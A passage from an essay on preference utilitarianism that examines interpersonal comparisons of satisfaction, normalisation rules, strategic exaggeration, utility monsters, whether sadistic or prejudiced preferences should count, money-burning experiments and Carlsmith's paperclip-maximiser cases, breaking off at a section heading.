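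Comparing agents is harder for someone who adds up satisfaction than for someone who adds up pleasure. A hedonist can hope to compare people's brain states, and someone who thinks a good life consists of health, friendship and knowledge can compare people's circumstances. A preference utilitarian has only a separate ranking for each agent, and nothing in one agent's ranking refers to another's.

### Preferring to be someone else

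Harsanyi's impartial observer compares people by imagining being each of them, with that person's tastes. Preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another are called extended preferences. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer being herself, with her tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish, or the reverse. If so, she has made a level comparison. If she can also rank lotteries over such alternatives, we can use the usual method of gambles to put both lives on one utility scale with a common unit.

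Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can coherently prefer to be Laurence, even though she knows that she could not possibly be him. They point out that beliefs about oneself raise the same puzzle, and borrow from the philosopher David Lewis the case of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still believe that he himself is Hume. Whatever explains how he can believe this should also explain how Makena can prefer to be Laurence. She can have this preference while knowing that she will remain Makena, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that he won't recover.

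A harder question is whose extended preferences should provide the scale. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would agree if we described the alternatives fully enough, including the causes of each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reply with a case from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more than understanding. Even if Olga knows all about the upbringing that makes bankers love banking, she may still prefer the life of an academic who loves academic work to that of a banker who loves banking. Neil may still prefer the banker's life. The causes of their different tastes also gave them different opinions of the lives that go with those tastes.

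Such disagreements can lead to contradictions. Suppose Olga and Neil would each rather live in London than in Paris. Suppose also that everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in Paris than Neil in London, and would rather be Neil in Paris than Olga in London. Each person's preferences are consistent. But a third party who respects both people's preferences about their own lives, and who also follows everyone when they all agree, must rank the four lives like this:

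Olga in London > Olga in Paris > Neil in London > Neil in Paris > Olga in London.

She is back where she started. Requiring anyone who imagines being Neil to adopt Neil's own ranking of his prospects would avoid this. Harsanyi required it out of respect for each person's view of his own interests, but Greaves and Lederman see no reason why a rational person's extended preferences must obey the rule. Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would prefer them to be frustrated if she had them. She can hold this view and still think that Neil should be free to pursue his career.

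One could also require that a rational, fully informed person never prefer a life that is worse for the person living it. The rule about Neil then follows, but so does the conclusion that two lives are incomparable whenever any two such people would rank them in opposite ways. In a country of any size, there will nearly always be two who would. If even one such person thought education a curse, we could not say whether an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one.

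The remaining option is to say that fully rational people all agree because their preferences match the facts about which lives are better. But on a preference theory, one life is better than another because fully rational people would prefer it, so this explanation is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational agents believe it, and then defining a rational agent as one with true beliefs about arithmetic.

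Their criticism seems to refute the idea that extended preferences make interpersonal comparisons true. It is a weaker objection to the everyday practice of imagining ourselves in someone else's position, because Olga may be a good judge of how much Neil would hate working in a library even if she would love it. But she is estimating a fact about Neil, and a preference utilitarian still has to explain what that fact is. Greaves and Lederman suggest that strength of desire might be a basic fact, comparable between people, as we assume when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Hardly anyone has developed this proposal in detail. Their other suggestion is to find a common scale in the structure of each agent's own ranking.

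### Giving every agent the same scale

The simplest way to do this is range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule. It sets each agent's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. P's and Q's original utilities already have this form, so the rule selects a.

Variance normalisation instead divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, which gives every agent's utilities the same spread around their average. P's average is 0.5 and each of her options is 0.5 away from it, so her standard deviation is 0.5. Q's average is 0.4, and his options differ from it by −0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. The squares of these differences average 0.155, so his standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.39. After each friend's utilities are divided by these figures, b is the winner.

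| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q's utility | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total after range normalisation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total with Q's utilities multiplied by ten | 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total after dividing by standard deviation | 2.25 | 2.54 | 1.27 | 2.00 |

The two rules weigh the friends' utilities differently. Moving from a to b lowers P's utility by 1 and raises Q's by 0.9, so b wins if a unit of Q's utility counts for more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, units of P's. Range normalisation counts it as 1 unit, which favours a, and variance normalisation counts it as about 1.27, which favours b.

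Sen thought that any such choice was arbitrary. He said it would be just as fair to set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. For P and Q, that rule gives a 0.5625 and b 0.625, so it ranks b above a, as variance normalisation does.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues that the choice isn't arbitrary. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for agents. It judges a rule by whether it gives everyone an equal say. An agent who is indifferent between all the options doesn't affect which one has the highest total, so we can measure an agent's say by how far her utilities are from indifference. Treat P's utilities as the point (1, 0, 0, 1) in a space with one dimension for each option. The nearest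 point of complete indifference is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1. Q's point is only about 0.79 from complete indifference. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising the agents' standard deviations equalises their distances.

This measures distance in the ordinary way, as with a ruler. If we measured it by the largest gap on any single option instead, the same argument would support range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right kind. They also object that range normalisation favours all-or-nothing agents like P, who sort every option into good or bad. Such agents use their whole scale in almost every decision, whereas someone who reserves 0 and 1 for rare extremes uses only the middle. This is a fair objection if the aim is equal influence, but it gives us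 no reason to think that P cares less about getting a than Q cares about getting b.

Normalised totals also depend on which options are available. Suppose holiday c is cancelled. This shouldn't matter, because P likes c no more than b and Q likes c less than b. But it changes both standard deviations, and the totals become about 2.34 for a and 2.22 for b, so variance normalisation switches to a. Range normalisation has a similar fault. If we add a fifth holiday that P rates at −1 and Q rates at 0, P's other utilities move closer together on her new scale, and b beats a by 1.5 to 1.1.

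When there are only two options, each rule gives every agent the same difference in satisfaction between them, however much the agent cares, so adding up satisfaction amounts to counting votes. In the public humiliation case, the victim would lose 8 and seven spectators would gain 1 each, so adding up on the original common scale protects him. If we normalise over the two options, he is outvoted seven to one. A third party who normalises in this way therefore has more need to exclude the spectators' preference than one who uses the original scale.

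Pairwise majority votes can also produce a cycle. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that every rule that normalises separately for each decision can produce such a cycle. They prefer to fix an agent's scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face. The victim's humiliation would then be measured on a scale that also includes illness, death and great happiness, and could count for much more than a spectator's evening out. But someone would have to decide which possible decisions to include and how likely each one is, and the totals depend on those choices.

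### Whether comparison is a moral choice

Normalisation might be meant to discover how strongly people prefer things, to provide a fair procedure that deliberately ignores real differences in strength, or to reach an agreement when there is no fact about strength to discover. In the last two cases, the scale comes from a decision about how to treat people.

Some economists take this view of all interpersonal comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reports that Lionel Robbins, whose criticism in the 1930s persuaded many economists to abandon such comparisons, considered them "purely normative" and without scientific content. Robbins still thought they had an important place in economics. On his view, if P and Q want different holidays, a third party who says that Q's gain is larger is expressing a judgement that Q's gain should count for more,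 rather than measuring anything.

If Robbins is right, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives less guidance than it seems to, because a third party who accepts its weighted sum must still settle much of any conflict herself by choosing the weights. His view also makes it harder to object that excluding a preference distorts the measurement of satisfaction, because on that view there is no such measurement. A utilitarian who gives sadism no weight would be making the same kind of moral decision she makes whenever she sets a scale for comparing agents' satisfaction.

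But not every comparison seems to be a moral decision. The person pays for the mosquito net because he believes the child will gain more than he loses. This looks like a belief about the child and himself that could be mistaken, and he holds it before he decides to help. Someone who cared nothing for the child could believe the same thing.

In 1995 Hausman argued instead that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences. He claimed that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, that it is unfair, and that a theory of well-being is untenable if it can't provide acceptable comparisons. Weintraub replied in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments fail to show that the zero-one rule is the only way, and that requiring ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories of the good too. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill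 and Ord also reject the claim that it is the only way, since they describe several other rules. Hausman could answer that another rule is a rival only if it also measures how strongly agents prefer things, and equal say isn't obviously a measure of that.

### Exaggerated preferences and utility monsters

If the third party relies on what people tell her, they have a reason to exaggerate. Q might claim that each of his preferences is ten times as strong as it really is, which won him holiday b at the start of the example. Normalisation prevents this by removing any common multiplier. But Q can still misreport how strong his preferences are relative to each other. Under range normalisation, he loses if he honestly scores holiday a at 0.1. If he reports 0 instead, a, b and d all tie at 1.0, and he has a chance of getting b. In general, a strategic agent under this rule will push middling scores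 to 0 or 1.

Variance normalisation makes extreme answers less effective, since a wider spread leads to a larger divisor, but it doesn't prevent lying. If P is honest, b wins. Suppose instead that she knows b is the option to beat, and reports 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, pretending to like c more and d less than she does. Her standard deviation falls to about 0.35, and a wins by 3.08 to 2.54. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalisation is vulnerable to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't make one agent a dictator.

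Another way to discourage exaggeration is a voting scheme in which people bid money for the policies they prefer, so that overstating a preference can be expensive. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) objects that such schemes favour the rich, to whom a dollar usually matters less. A wealthy resident might bid $5,000 to keep a bus route off his street, while a cleaner who can't get to work without the bus can offer only $50. The bids show how each of them values the route against money, but not which of them cares more about it. Economists make the same mistake when they approve a policy whenever the winners could afford to compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman point out that this test in effect assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

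Adding up satisfaction can lead to a conclusion that many people reject, even when everyone reports their satisfaction honestly. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose the monster and ten ordinary people have eleven loaves to share. Each ordinary person gains 2 from a first loaf and nothing from a second, but the monster gains 3 from every loaf. If everyone gets one loaf, the total is 10 × 2 + 3 = 23. If the monster gets all eleven, the total is 33, so an agent that ranks outcomes by total satisfaction must prefer to give the other ten nothing.

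Excluding antisocial preferences wouldn't help them, because the monster has no wish to see anyone starve and would be just as content if the bread came from somewhere else. The case is an objection to sum-ranking itself. It depends on the same reasoning that most people accept for the mosquito net, that a resource should go to whoever gains most from it.

Normalisation would protect the ten. If we set each agent's utility at 0 for no bread and 1 for all eleven loaves, a first loaf is worth 1 to an ordinary person and each loaf is worth only 1/11 to the monster. The highest total then comes from giving everyone one loaf. Normalising also favours buying the mosquito net, provided that the scales cover whole lives, because the child's survival takes up most of her scale and $5 takes up almost none of the donor's. These results are probably the best argument for normalising even when we know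 that some agents feel more strongly than others. But it also ignores differences that seem to matter. If one patient suffers twice as much as another from the same illnesses, both get the same scale and her extra suffering doesn't count. Equal scales also don't protect anyone from being outweighed by a large number of agents, including any that someone creates in order to win.

### What rough comparisons can settle

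The third party may not need an exact exchange rate. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question we can answer without a precise scale. He proposed adding up utilities with every set of weights that seems reasonable, and calling one outcome better only if it has the higher total under all of them. If Nero gains 1 from the fire and each of a million other Romans loses 1, the fire is worse than no fire even if a unit of his utility might count for as much as a thousand of theirs.

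The method gives an incomplete ranking, but it can still settle conflicts that the Pareto principle can't. In the holiday example, the strong Pareto principle eliminates c and d, because b is better than c for Q and no worse for P, and a is better than d for Q and no worse for P. It doesn't rank a against b. If we are confident that a unit of Q's utility counts for between half as much and exactly as much as a unit of P's, a ranks above b at every rate in that range. If it might count for anything from half as much to twice as much, the range includes rates on both sides of 1.11, so the conflict remains unresolved.

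Pivato argues that we can make rough comparisons. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, she is better off than he is on any theory of well-being. People also make similar comparisons within their own lives. Someone who says that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes. So is anyone deciding whether to have psychotherapy or take an addictive drug, since either may change what they want. Memory helps us make these comparisons in a way that it can't for other people, but they suggest that differences in taste don't make comparison impossible. Pivato thinks that rough comparisons are enough to decide whether to tax the extremely rich to help the extremely poor, pay for disaster relief, or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

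Pivato allows for two ways to understand the cases that rough comparisons leave open. There may be an exact truth about whether Zara or Juan gains more, which we don't know. A third party who believes this can act on her best estimate, as she would with any other uncertain fact. Or there may be no such truth, in which case an estimate makes no sense and she needs another way to choose, such as a coin toss or a negotiation.

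To apply the method to the ten spectators, suppose a unit of the victim's utility might count for between half and twice as much as a unit of one of theirs. His loss of 8 then equals the combined gains of between 4 and 16 spectators. With three spectators, the humiliation is wrong at every reasonable rate. With ten, the comparison is too rough to settle whether it is wrong, and with seventeen, the humiliation increases total utility at every reasonable rate.

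## Counting every preference

Once there are seventeen spectators, their gains exceed the victim's loss at every reasonable exchange rate, so more careful comparisons of satisfaction can't protect him. One response is to stop counting the spectators' preferences. Some utilitarians reject this and advise the third party to give a cruel preference the same weight as any other. They predict that satisfying it will hardly ever produce the most satisfaction overall.

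### Why a utilitarian might exclude nothing

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Chang quotes, held that "there are no pleasures which are intrinsically bad". Smart thought that sadists repel us because, in the world as we know it, they invariably do harm. If so, our distaste for sadism is a distaste for its consequences, and the sum already includes the victim's suffering. Suppose a castaway enjoys imagining that his enemies are in agony, when in fact they are thriving. Nobody is worse off for it, so on Smart's view his enjoyment slightly improves the world, and anyone who disagrees must be objecting to something other than consequences.

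Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study law and economics, defend welfarism by arguing that following any other standard sometimes means choosing a law that makes everyone worse off. They expect a sadist's gain to be smaller than everyone else's combined losses. They add that a law against what some people want may eventually change what those people want. They would also count people's "tastes for fairness", which can help the victim. If a hundred outsiders each lose 0.1 because the humiliation offends them, the total falls by 10 and the ten spectators no longer prevail.

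The philosopher R. M. Hare gives an argument for counting cruel preferences in an essay that Sen and Williams reprint. He thinks that when I make a moral judgement, I prescribe for every situation of the same kind, whichever role I might occupy in it. I should therefore do for each person what I would wish done for me if I were in his place and had his desires. When several people are affected, Hare borrows a device from C. I. Lewis and imagines occupying all their situations in turn, in random order. Harsanyi's observer has one chance in eleven of being the victim, but someone who follows Hare imagines being the victim and each of the ten spectators, so she gains 1 ten times and loses 8 once. Since she might be any of them, Hare concludes that everyone's interests must get a positive weight. If she gave the spectators' wish no weight, she would be ignoring what she would want in their place.

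She may object that she has an ideal of a society without cruelty. Hare replies that an ideal is a kind of desire. In his view, she may count hers among the desires of the people affected, at the strength with which she holds it, but she may not use it to decide which of other people's desires to count. Someone who excludes the spectators' preference does that, and so substitutes her own values for theirs. Williams had called it absurd to expect a person to set aside his own projects when the utilitarian calculation goes against them. Hare answers that Christian humility makes the same demand.

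This is a good argument against excluding preferences merely because we dislike them, but it is less clear that it rules out all exclusion. Chang accepts Hare's premise that equal interests deserve equal weight, but asks why this should mean considering only how much people want something and not what they want. A judge, for example, can treat two claimants equally and still ask each what the claim is for.

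### A despised minority and a tortured man

Williams imagined a minority whom most citizens despise so much that they find even the knowledge of its presence "very disagreeable". He observed that a utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the group, especially if the minority was small and the prejudice severe. For example, if removal lowers the utility of each of 100 members by 50 units and raises that of each of 10,000 other citizens by 1, total utility rises by 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000. Williams asked whether the prejudiced people's discomfort should count at all.

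The citizens in this case want the minority gone, but they would be equally content if it had never existed. They aren't sadists, so a rule that excluded only the desire for harm for its own sake would not apply to them. The case is also harder for anyone who wants to exclude their preference, because that means disregarding real distress and not just enjoyment.

Sen's comparison of taxing a rich man with letting a poorer man torture him tests the same claim without large numbers. Each man ends up with the same utility under the tax as under the torture, so a welfarist has no reason to prefer the tax. In Sen's version, the poorer man also gains more than the rich man loses, so a sum-ranker has to prefer even the torture to doing nothing.

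A defender of counting every preference can reply that the numbers are misleading. Torture that is no worse for its victim than a tax bill must be very mild, or the tax must be ruinous, and people who recoil from the example are probably imagining real torture. This reply has some force. But suppose the policy only let the poor man pull the rich man's hair for half an hour. Many people would still think his enjoyment a worse reason for the policy than the food he could buy with the tax money.

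### Hare's reply that the cases are fantastic

Hare doesn't deny that, on his theory, a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause. But he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. He gives three reasons why a sadist's desires will also be outweighed: the victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or be cured, and letting them have their way has enormous side effects.

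If the ten spectators might pick on any stranger, the side effects could easily outweigh the humiliation's net gain of 2. If 1,000 people in the town each lose 0.05 by worrying that they will be next, they lose 50 in total, and the net gain becomes a net loss of 48. The same fear gives less protection to Williams's minority, because the majority know that they don't belong to the group and will never be next.

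Hare also explains why our horror at such cases is poor evidence against his theory. He imagines an archangel who always knows which action produces the most utility, and who has to bring up ordinary children. The archangel will teach them fairly simple principles rather than teach them to calculate on every occasion, since they lack the time and the information and will deceive themselves in their own favour. He will make these principles so much a part of them that they can't break one without "the greatest repugnance". When choosing the principles, he weights each possible case by how likely his pupils are to meet it, so bizarre cases count for almost nothing. Careful calculation still has a place when two principles conflict, when a case is very unusual in some way, or when people are deciding what to teach the next generation.

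Children brought up in this way will be appalled at the idea that ten people's amusement could justify humiliating a man. They will be appalled even in the rare case where humiliating him would increase total satisfaction, so their reaction doesn't show that the theory is wrong about that case. Hare could even approve of teaching them that enjoyment of cruelty never counts, if people who tried to weigh it would too often get the answer wrong. Excluding the preference would then be a means of increasing total satisfaction, and would have no point for someone who didn't care about the total.

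Sen and Williams doubt that people could live like this. If one person thinks in both ways, she must feel the greatest repugnance at cruelty on most days and regard that repugnance as a useful device when she has time to reflect. Whether the feeling would survive is an empirical question. If different people do the two kinds of thinking, a utilitarian elite manages a population that doesn't share its beliefs, which Sen and Williams call "Government House utilitarianism".

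### Numbers in place of intensity

Chang's main answer to Hare is that the Nazis' desires could be weak and still outweigh their victims' if enough people shared them. Harsanyi had made the same point in a volume of essays on Hare. Hare replied that the necessary ratio of persecutors to victims would be close to fantasy, and that we do better to reform our institutions so that people give up harmful pleasures. Chang finds this no more plausible as a reason to oppose genocide, because it makes the wrong depend on whether the persecutors can change. We would still oppose them if we knew that they couldn't.

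Suppose we grant Hare that the victim of the humiliation loses 800 instead of 8. Ten spectators who gain 1 each no longer outweigh that loss. But if a broadcaster shows the event to a million viewers and each gains only 0.01, their gains add up to 10,000. None of these viewers is a fanatic, and an audience of that size is realistic for a popular programme.

Hare could answer that the side effects grow with the audience. If each viewer also loses 0.02 through fear of being chosen, the million viewers are worse off on balance, before we consider the victim. This reply is fair when the producers might pick anyone, but it fails when they always take their victims from a group the viewers don't belong to.

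Chang adds that such preferences can decide ordinary political questions. Suppose a town is considering whether to let a religious minority build a hall. The hall would give its 200 users 5 units of satisfaction each, or 1,000 in all, and the traffic would reduce the neighbours' satisfaction by 900. If 2,000 other residents dislike the religion enough to lose 0.1 each, their combined loss of 200 turns a net gain of 100 into a net loss of 100. Even a mild prejudice can change the outcome if it is common and the decision is close.

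Hare can say that officials should follow a principle of ignoring religious prejudice, because trying to measure it would make things worse. That is sensible advice, but it implies that the town ought to refuse permission if the measurements were right and there were no side effects. The US Supreme Court took a stronger position in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites. It held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had remarried across racial lines. Private prejudices might be beyond the law's reach, the court said, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect." The judges were interpreting a constitution rather than adding up satisfaction, but they still had to say that a preference didn't count.

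### Experiments in destroying other people's money

Hare's defence relies on claims about how often and how strongly people want to hurt each other. Economists have tested the first claim by letting people destroy one another's money.

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, who played in groups of four behind screens. Everyone first built up money by betting. Two players in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, also received larger stakes and a gift, so they ended up with about £11 on average and the other two with about £6. Each player could then anonymously reduce, or "burn", the others' money. Players gained nothing by burning and paid between 2p and 25p for each pound they destroyed, depending on the session. No one would play again, so burning couldn't influence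 how others behaved in later games.

In the main results, 62.5% of the players burned money, and the average player lost 48.7% of her earnings to burning. Raising the price made little difference until it reached 25p. To check whether people had misunderstood the game, Zizzo and Oswald explained the rules aloud and removed those who still seemed confused. Of the remaining players, 58% burned money.

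The burners weren't necessarily spiteful. They tended to take most from the richest player, and players who had received no gift paid attention to whether others had won their money or been given it. Those who had received a gift seemed to burn partly because they expected others to burn them. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that envy or a concern for fairness could explain the results. In a later version, described in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so a burner whose choice took effect had nothing to avenge. Almost half the subjects still burned, eliminating about 23% of the others' earnings. Three in four tended to take more from those who had more. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues found in *Egalitarian motives in humans* that people will pay to raise others' incomes as well as to lower them, even when there is no cooperation to reward, which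 also suggests that they want to reduce inequality.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove these motives. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round of work, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. The partners had the same expected earnings, so there was no injustice to correct. In one version, students could see what their partners had done, and they destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions. In the other, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, which made it hard to know whom to blame. The rate rose to 39.4%, and it didn't depend on how much the student making the decision had earned.

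The difference suggests that many students held back only because they feared retaliation. But destroying money was free, so the choice doesn't show that anyone strongly wanted to do it. Abbink and Sadrieh also concede that some students may have wanted to end up with more than their partner, or destroyed money first because they expected their partner to do the same. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play only once, which removed any strategic reason to destroy money, and made destruction costly. People destroyed money significantly more often when it might have been lost anyway.

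*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of these games, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, and found that people destroyed others' income in about 30% of the decisions in which they could. The average was 23% in money-burning games like Zizzo and Oswald's and 34% in games like Abbink and Sadrieh's. The rate was lower when other people were watching. Field experiments produced more destruction than laboratory ones, so the behavior doesn't seem to be peculiar to the laboratory. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes one field experiment, in which Sebastian Prediger and colleagues found that 40% of herders from poor rangelands in southern Namibia burned their partner's money, compared with about 23% of those from more productive areas.

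These results make it hard to dismiss mild hostility as a philosopher's invention, but they give less information about its strength. Suppose someone would pay up to 30p to have a pound of another person's money destroyed, and that money matters equally to everyone. Her gain is much smaller than the victim's loss, as Hare would expect. But even moderate spite can outweigh that loss if several people direct it at the same target. If five people feel as she does about the same pound, its destruction is worth £1.50 to them in total, which is more than the victim's £1 loss plus the 25p it costs to destroy the money.

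The experiments don't settle whether that £1.50 should count. We could ask whether a burner's satisfaction is worth anything even if no one ever burned money, though the question would be more urgent if everyone did. The experiments do reveal a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to exclude spite but not a sense of fairness. Even with anonymous players and complete control over the rules, the experimenters disagree about why people burn money. A third party who counts every preference avoids this difficulty because they don't need to know the burner's motive.

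### Agents that nobody would think to serve

The conflicts discussed so far have been between humans, but someone who counts every preference also has to decide whether anything else has preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers Clippy, an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. If he imagines Clippy as a conscious being that lies awake at night hoping for more paperclips, he is willing to make it a few. If he imagines a factory that runs sophisticated software and feels nothing, his sympathy soon disappears.

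This difference is hard to justify if all that matters is satisfying preferences. Neither a preference nor its satisfaction obviously requires any feeling. If something has preferences whenever attributing them to it helps us predict its behaviour, then corporations, viruses and perhaps thermostats have them too. We could count only the preferences of conscious beings, but then we would be ignoring some preferences because of who holds them, and we would need a reason that doesn't come from the idea of satisfaction.

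Suppose every agent that qualifies gets equal weight. Carlsmith imagines so many paperclip maximisers in distant star systems that building paperclip factories here would satisfy more preferences than saving lives. The maximisers will never meet us or find out what we did. He also imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems with random goals, while a preference utilitarian in another part of the universe struggles to keep up with what they all want. Nobody in either story is malicious, so excluding sadistic preferences wouldn't help. Carlsmith thinks he would rather build a good future than let his efforts depend on whatever goals the machine happened to produce.

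His most direct challenge to Hare involves sadists scattered across the universe who all want someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert. They will never see the desert or learn what happens there. Hare's usual replies don't work in this case. The victim's suffering is more intense than any one sadist's desire, but there can be as many sadists as we like. They are too far away for anyone to cure them or offer them other amusements, and what happens in the desert has no effect on anyone else.

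This case isn't a problem for Smart, since people who never learn that their wish has come true get no pleasure from it. It is a problem for Hare, because he holds that frustrating my desire harms me even if I never know about it. He needs this view to explain why it is wrong to break a promise to a dying man to look after his children. We could avoid the conclusion about the sadists by counting a preference only if the agent finds out that it has been satisfied, but we would then have to say that the dying man loses nothing when we break the promise. Hare could still reply that the case is far-fetched. That seems a reasonable defence of the principles we teach children, but it doesn't explain why the suffering would be right.

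Carlsmith compares the sadists with a crowd of distant paperclip maximisers who want a patch of desert turned into paperclips, while one conservationist wants it left as sand. The preferences can have the same strengths in both cases. A preference utilitarian is likely to accept the paperclips, so she can't reject the suffering just because of how many people want each outcome and how strongly. She also can't easily exclude the sadists' preferences if she counted everyone's preferences to avoid imposing her own will on them. Carlsmith takes these cases to show that he isn't a preference utilitarian.

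### Creating preferences and changing them

Paperclip maximisers also raise the question of whether to create an agent because its preferences would then be satisfied. If the materials needed to build Clippy would make more paperclips than it could produce in its lifetime, Clippy would prefer that we make the paperclips instead of building it. Respecting this means giving weight to the preferences of an agent that doesn't exist. But there are infinitely many possible agents, and for every one that prefers X to Y we can describe another that prefers Y to X.

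If we count only agents that actually exist, and add each satisfied preference to the total, we should fill the universe with tiny agents whose only preference is that two plus two equals four. We could instead aim only to minimise frustrated preferences. This removes the reason to create those agents, but it makes an empty universe better than a paradise in which somebody gets a paper cut.

The third party can also change the preferences of people who already exist. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by altering either the world or the preference. Sometimes altering the preference seems right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents may do best to interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to spend it by the sea or in the mountains,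 a friend might try to persuade one of them to prefer the other's choice.

But if total satisfaction is all that matters, we needn't stop there. Zinke describes a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Once everybody is connected, satisfaction is as high as it can be for the people who exist. Most people want to keep their present desires, but this doesn't answer the problem, because the machine can remove that desire first.

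Most of us would not call this a success. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences when we can and change them only when we can't. The rule is attractive, but she argues that preference utilitarianism gives no reason for it. To justify it, we would have to appeal to something like a person's autonomy, or the value of being the author of one's own desires.

The rule is also of little help when preferences conflict, because they cannot all be satisfied. Suppose the third party can alter the ten spectators so that a quiet evening pleases them as much as the humiliation would have. The victim then loses nothing, and the total satisfaction is 10. If she instead alters the victim so that he gains 8 from being humiliated, the total is 10 + 8 = 18. Someone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction should therefore alter the victim.

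*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a way to block this. It adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines a pill that would make him abandon his spouse, friends and career, and become happier doing something else. The essay denies that the pill would be better for him if he doesn't want to take it. His new desires would be satisfied, but if he never takes the pill he will never have them, so their absence makes no one worse off. The essay favours what it calls preference-affecting views, which give us reason to satisfy preferences but no reason to create new ones that will be satisfied. The drawback is that these views also give us no reason to bring happy people into existence for those people's own sake.

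On such a view, the victim's manufactured desire can't make up for frustrating his original one, so altering him is no better than humiliating him against his will. But the same is true of the spectators. Replacing their original preference with a taste for quiet evenings leaves it unsatisfied, and their new contentment doesn't compensate. So curing sadists, which Hare thought would often keep them from winning, now has a drawback too. If the third party counts only the preferences that the eleven people started with, the humiliation still comes out ahead by 2.

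## Excluding preferences about other people

A utilitarian who wants to protect the victim however many people are watching has to leave some preferences out of the sum. Harsanyi leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Dworkin leaves out every preference about what other people get or do, even the kind ones, because he thinks counting them is a form of double counting. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political theorist Goodin looks to an agent's own wider preferences for reasons to ignore the nasty ones, which he calls laundering.

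### Dividing each agent's utility in two

To exclude one preference and keep the rest of what a person wants, the third party has to divide his utility function. Write uᵢ(x) for agent i's utility in outcome x, rᵢ(x) for the part she retains and mᵢ(x) for the part she removes, so that

uᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) + mᵢ(x).

Someone who counts everything ranks outcomes by the total of the u's. Someone who excludes preferences ranks them by

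r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x).

Each spectator's gain of 1 comes entirely from malice, so m = 1 and r = 0. The victim's whole loss is retained, so his r = −8. The retained parts add up to −8 however large the crowd is. The spectators' wishes for food, shelter and decent entertainment stay in the total.

The formula assumes that the two parts can be separated, which may not be true. Suppose a spectator values a concert at 2 and a humiliation at 1, but values a concert with the humiliation in the interval at 5. We can't divide the 5 into a fixed amount for the music and a fixed amount for the cruelty. If we count what the evening would be worth to her without her malice, we retain 2. If we subtract only the value of the humiliation by itself, we retain 4. It seems better to retain 2, since the rest depends on somebody's being humiliated, but then we have to guess what she would enjoy if she weren't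 malicious.

Excluding malicious preferences may not protect the victim, even when they can be separated cleanly from innocent ones. Suppose each spectator gets 0.85 of his satisfaction from malice and 0.15 from the band that plays at the event. With 54 spectators, the satisfaction that still counts is 54 × 0.15 = 8.1, slightly more than the victim's loss of 8. Letting the band play without the victim raises the total from 0.1 to 8.1, but this solution works only because the spectators can get the innocent part of what they want without harming the victim.

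If the third party also puts everyone on an equal scale, it matters whether she does this before or after excluding preferences. Suppose a man's utilities run from 0 to 1, with 0.9 of that range due to hatred and 0.1 to his taste in music. If she removes the hatred and then stretches what remains to run from 0 to 1, his musical tastes count ten times as much as before. To avoid rewarding him for his hatred, she would have to set the scales first and exclude the hatred afterwards.

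### Why not just forbid the humiliation?

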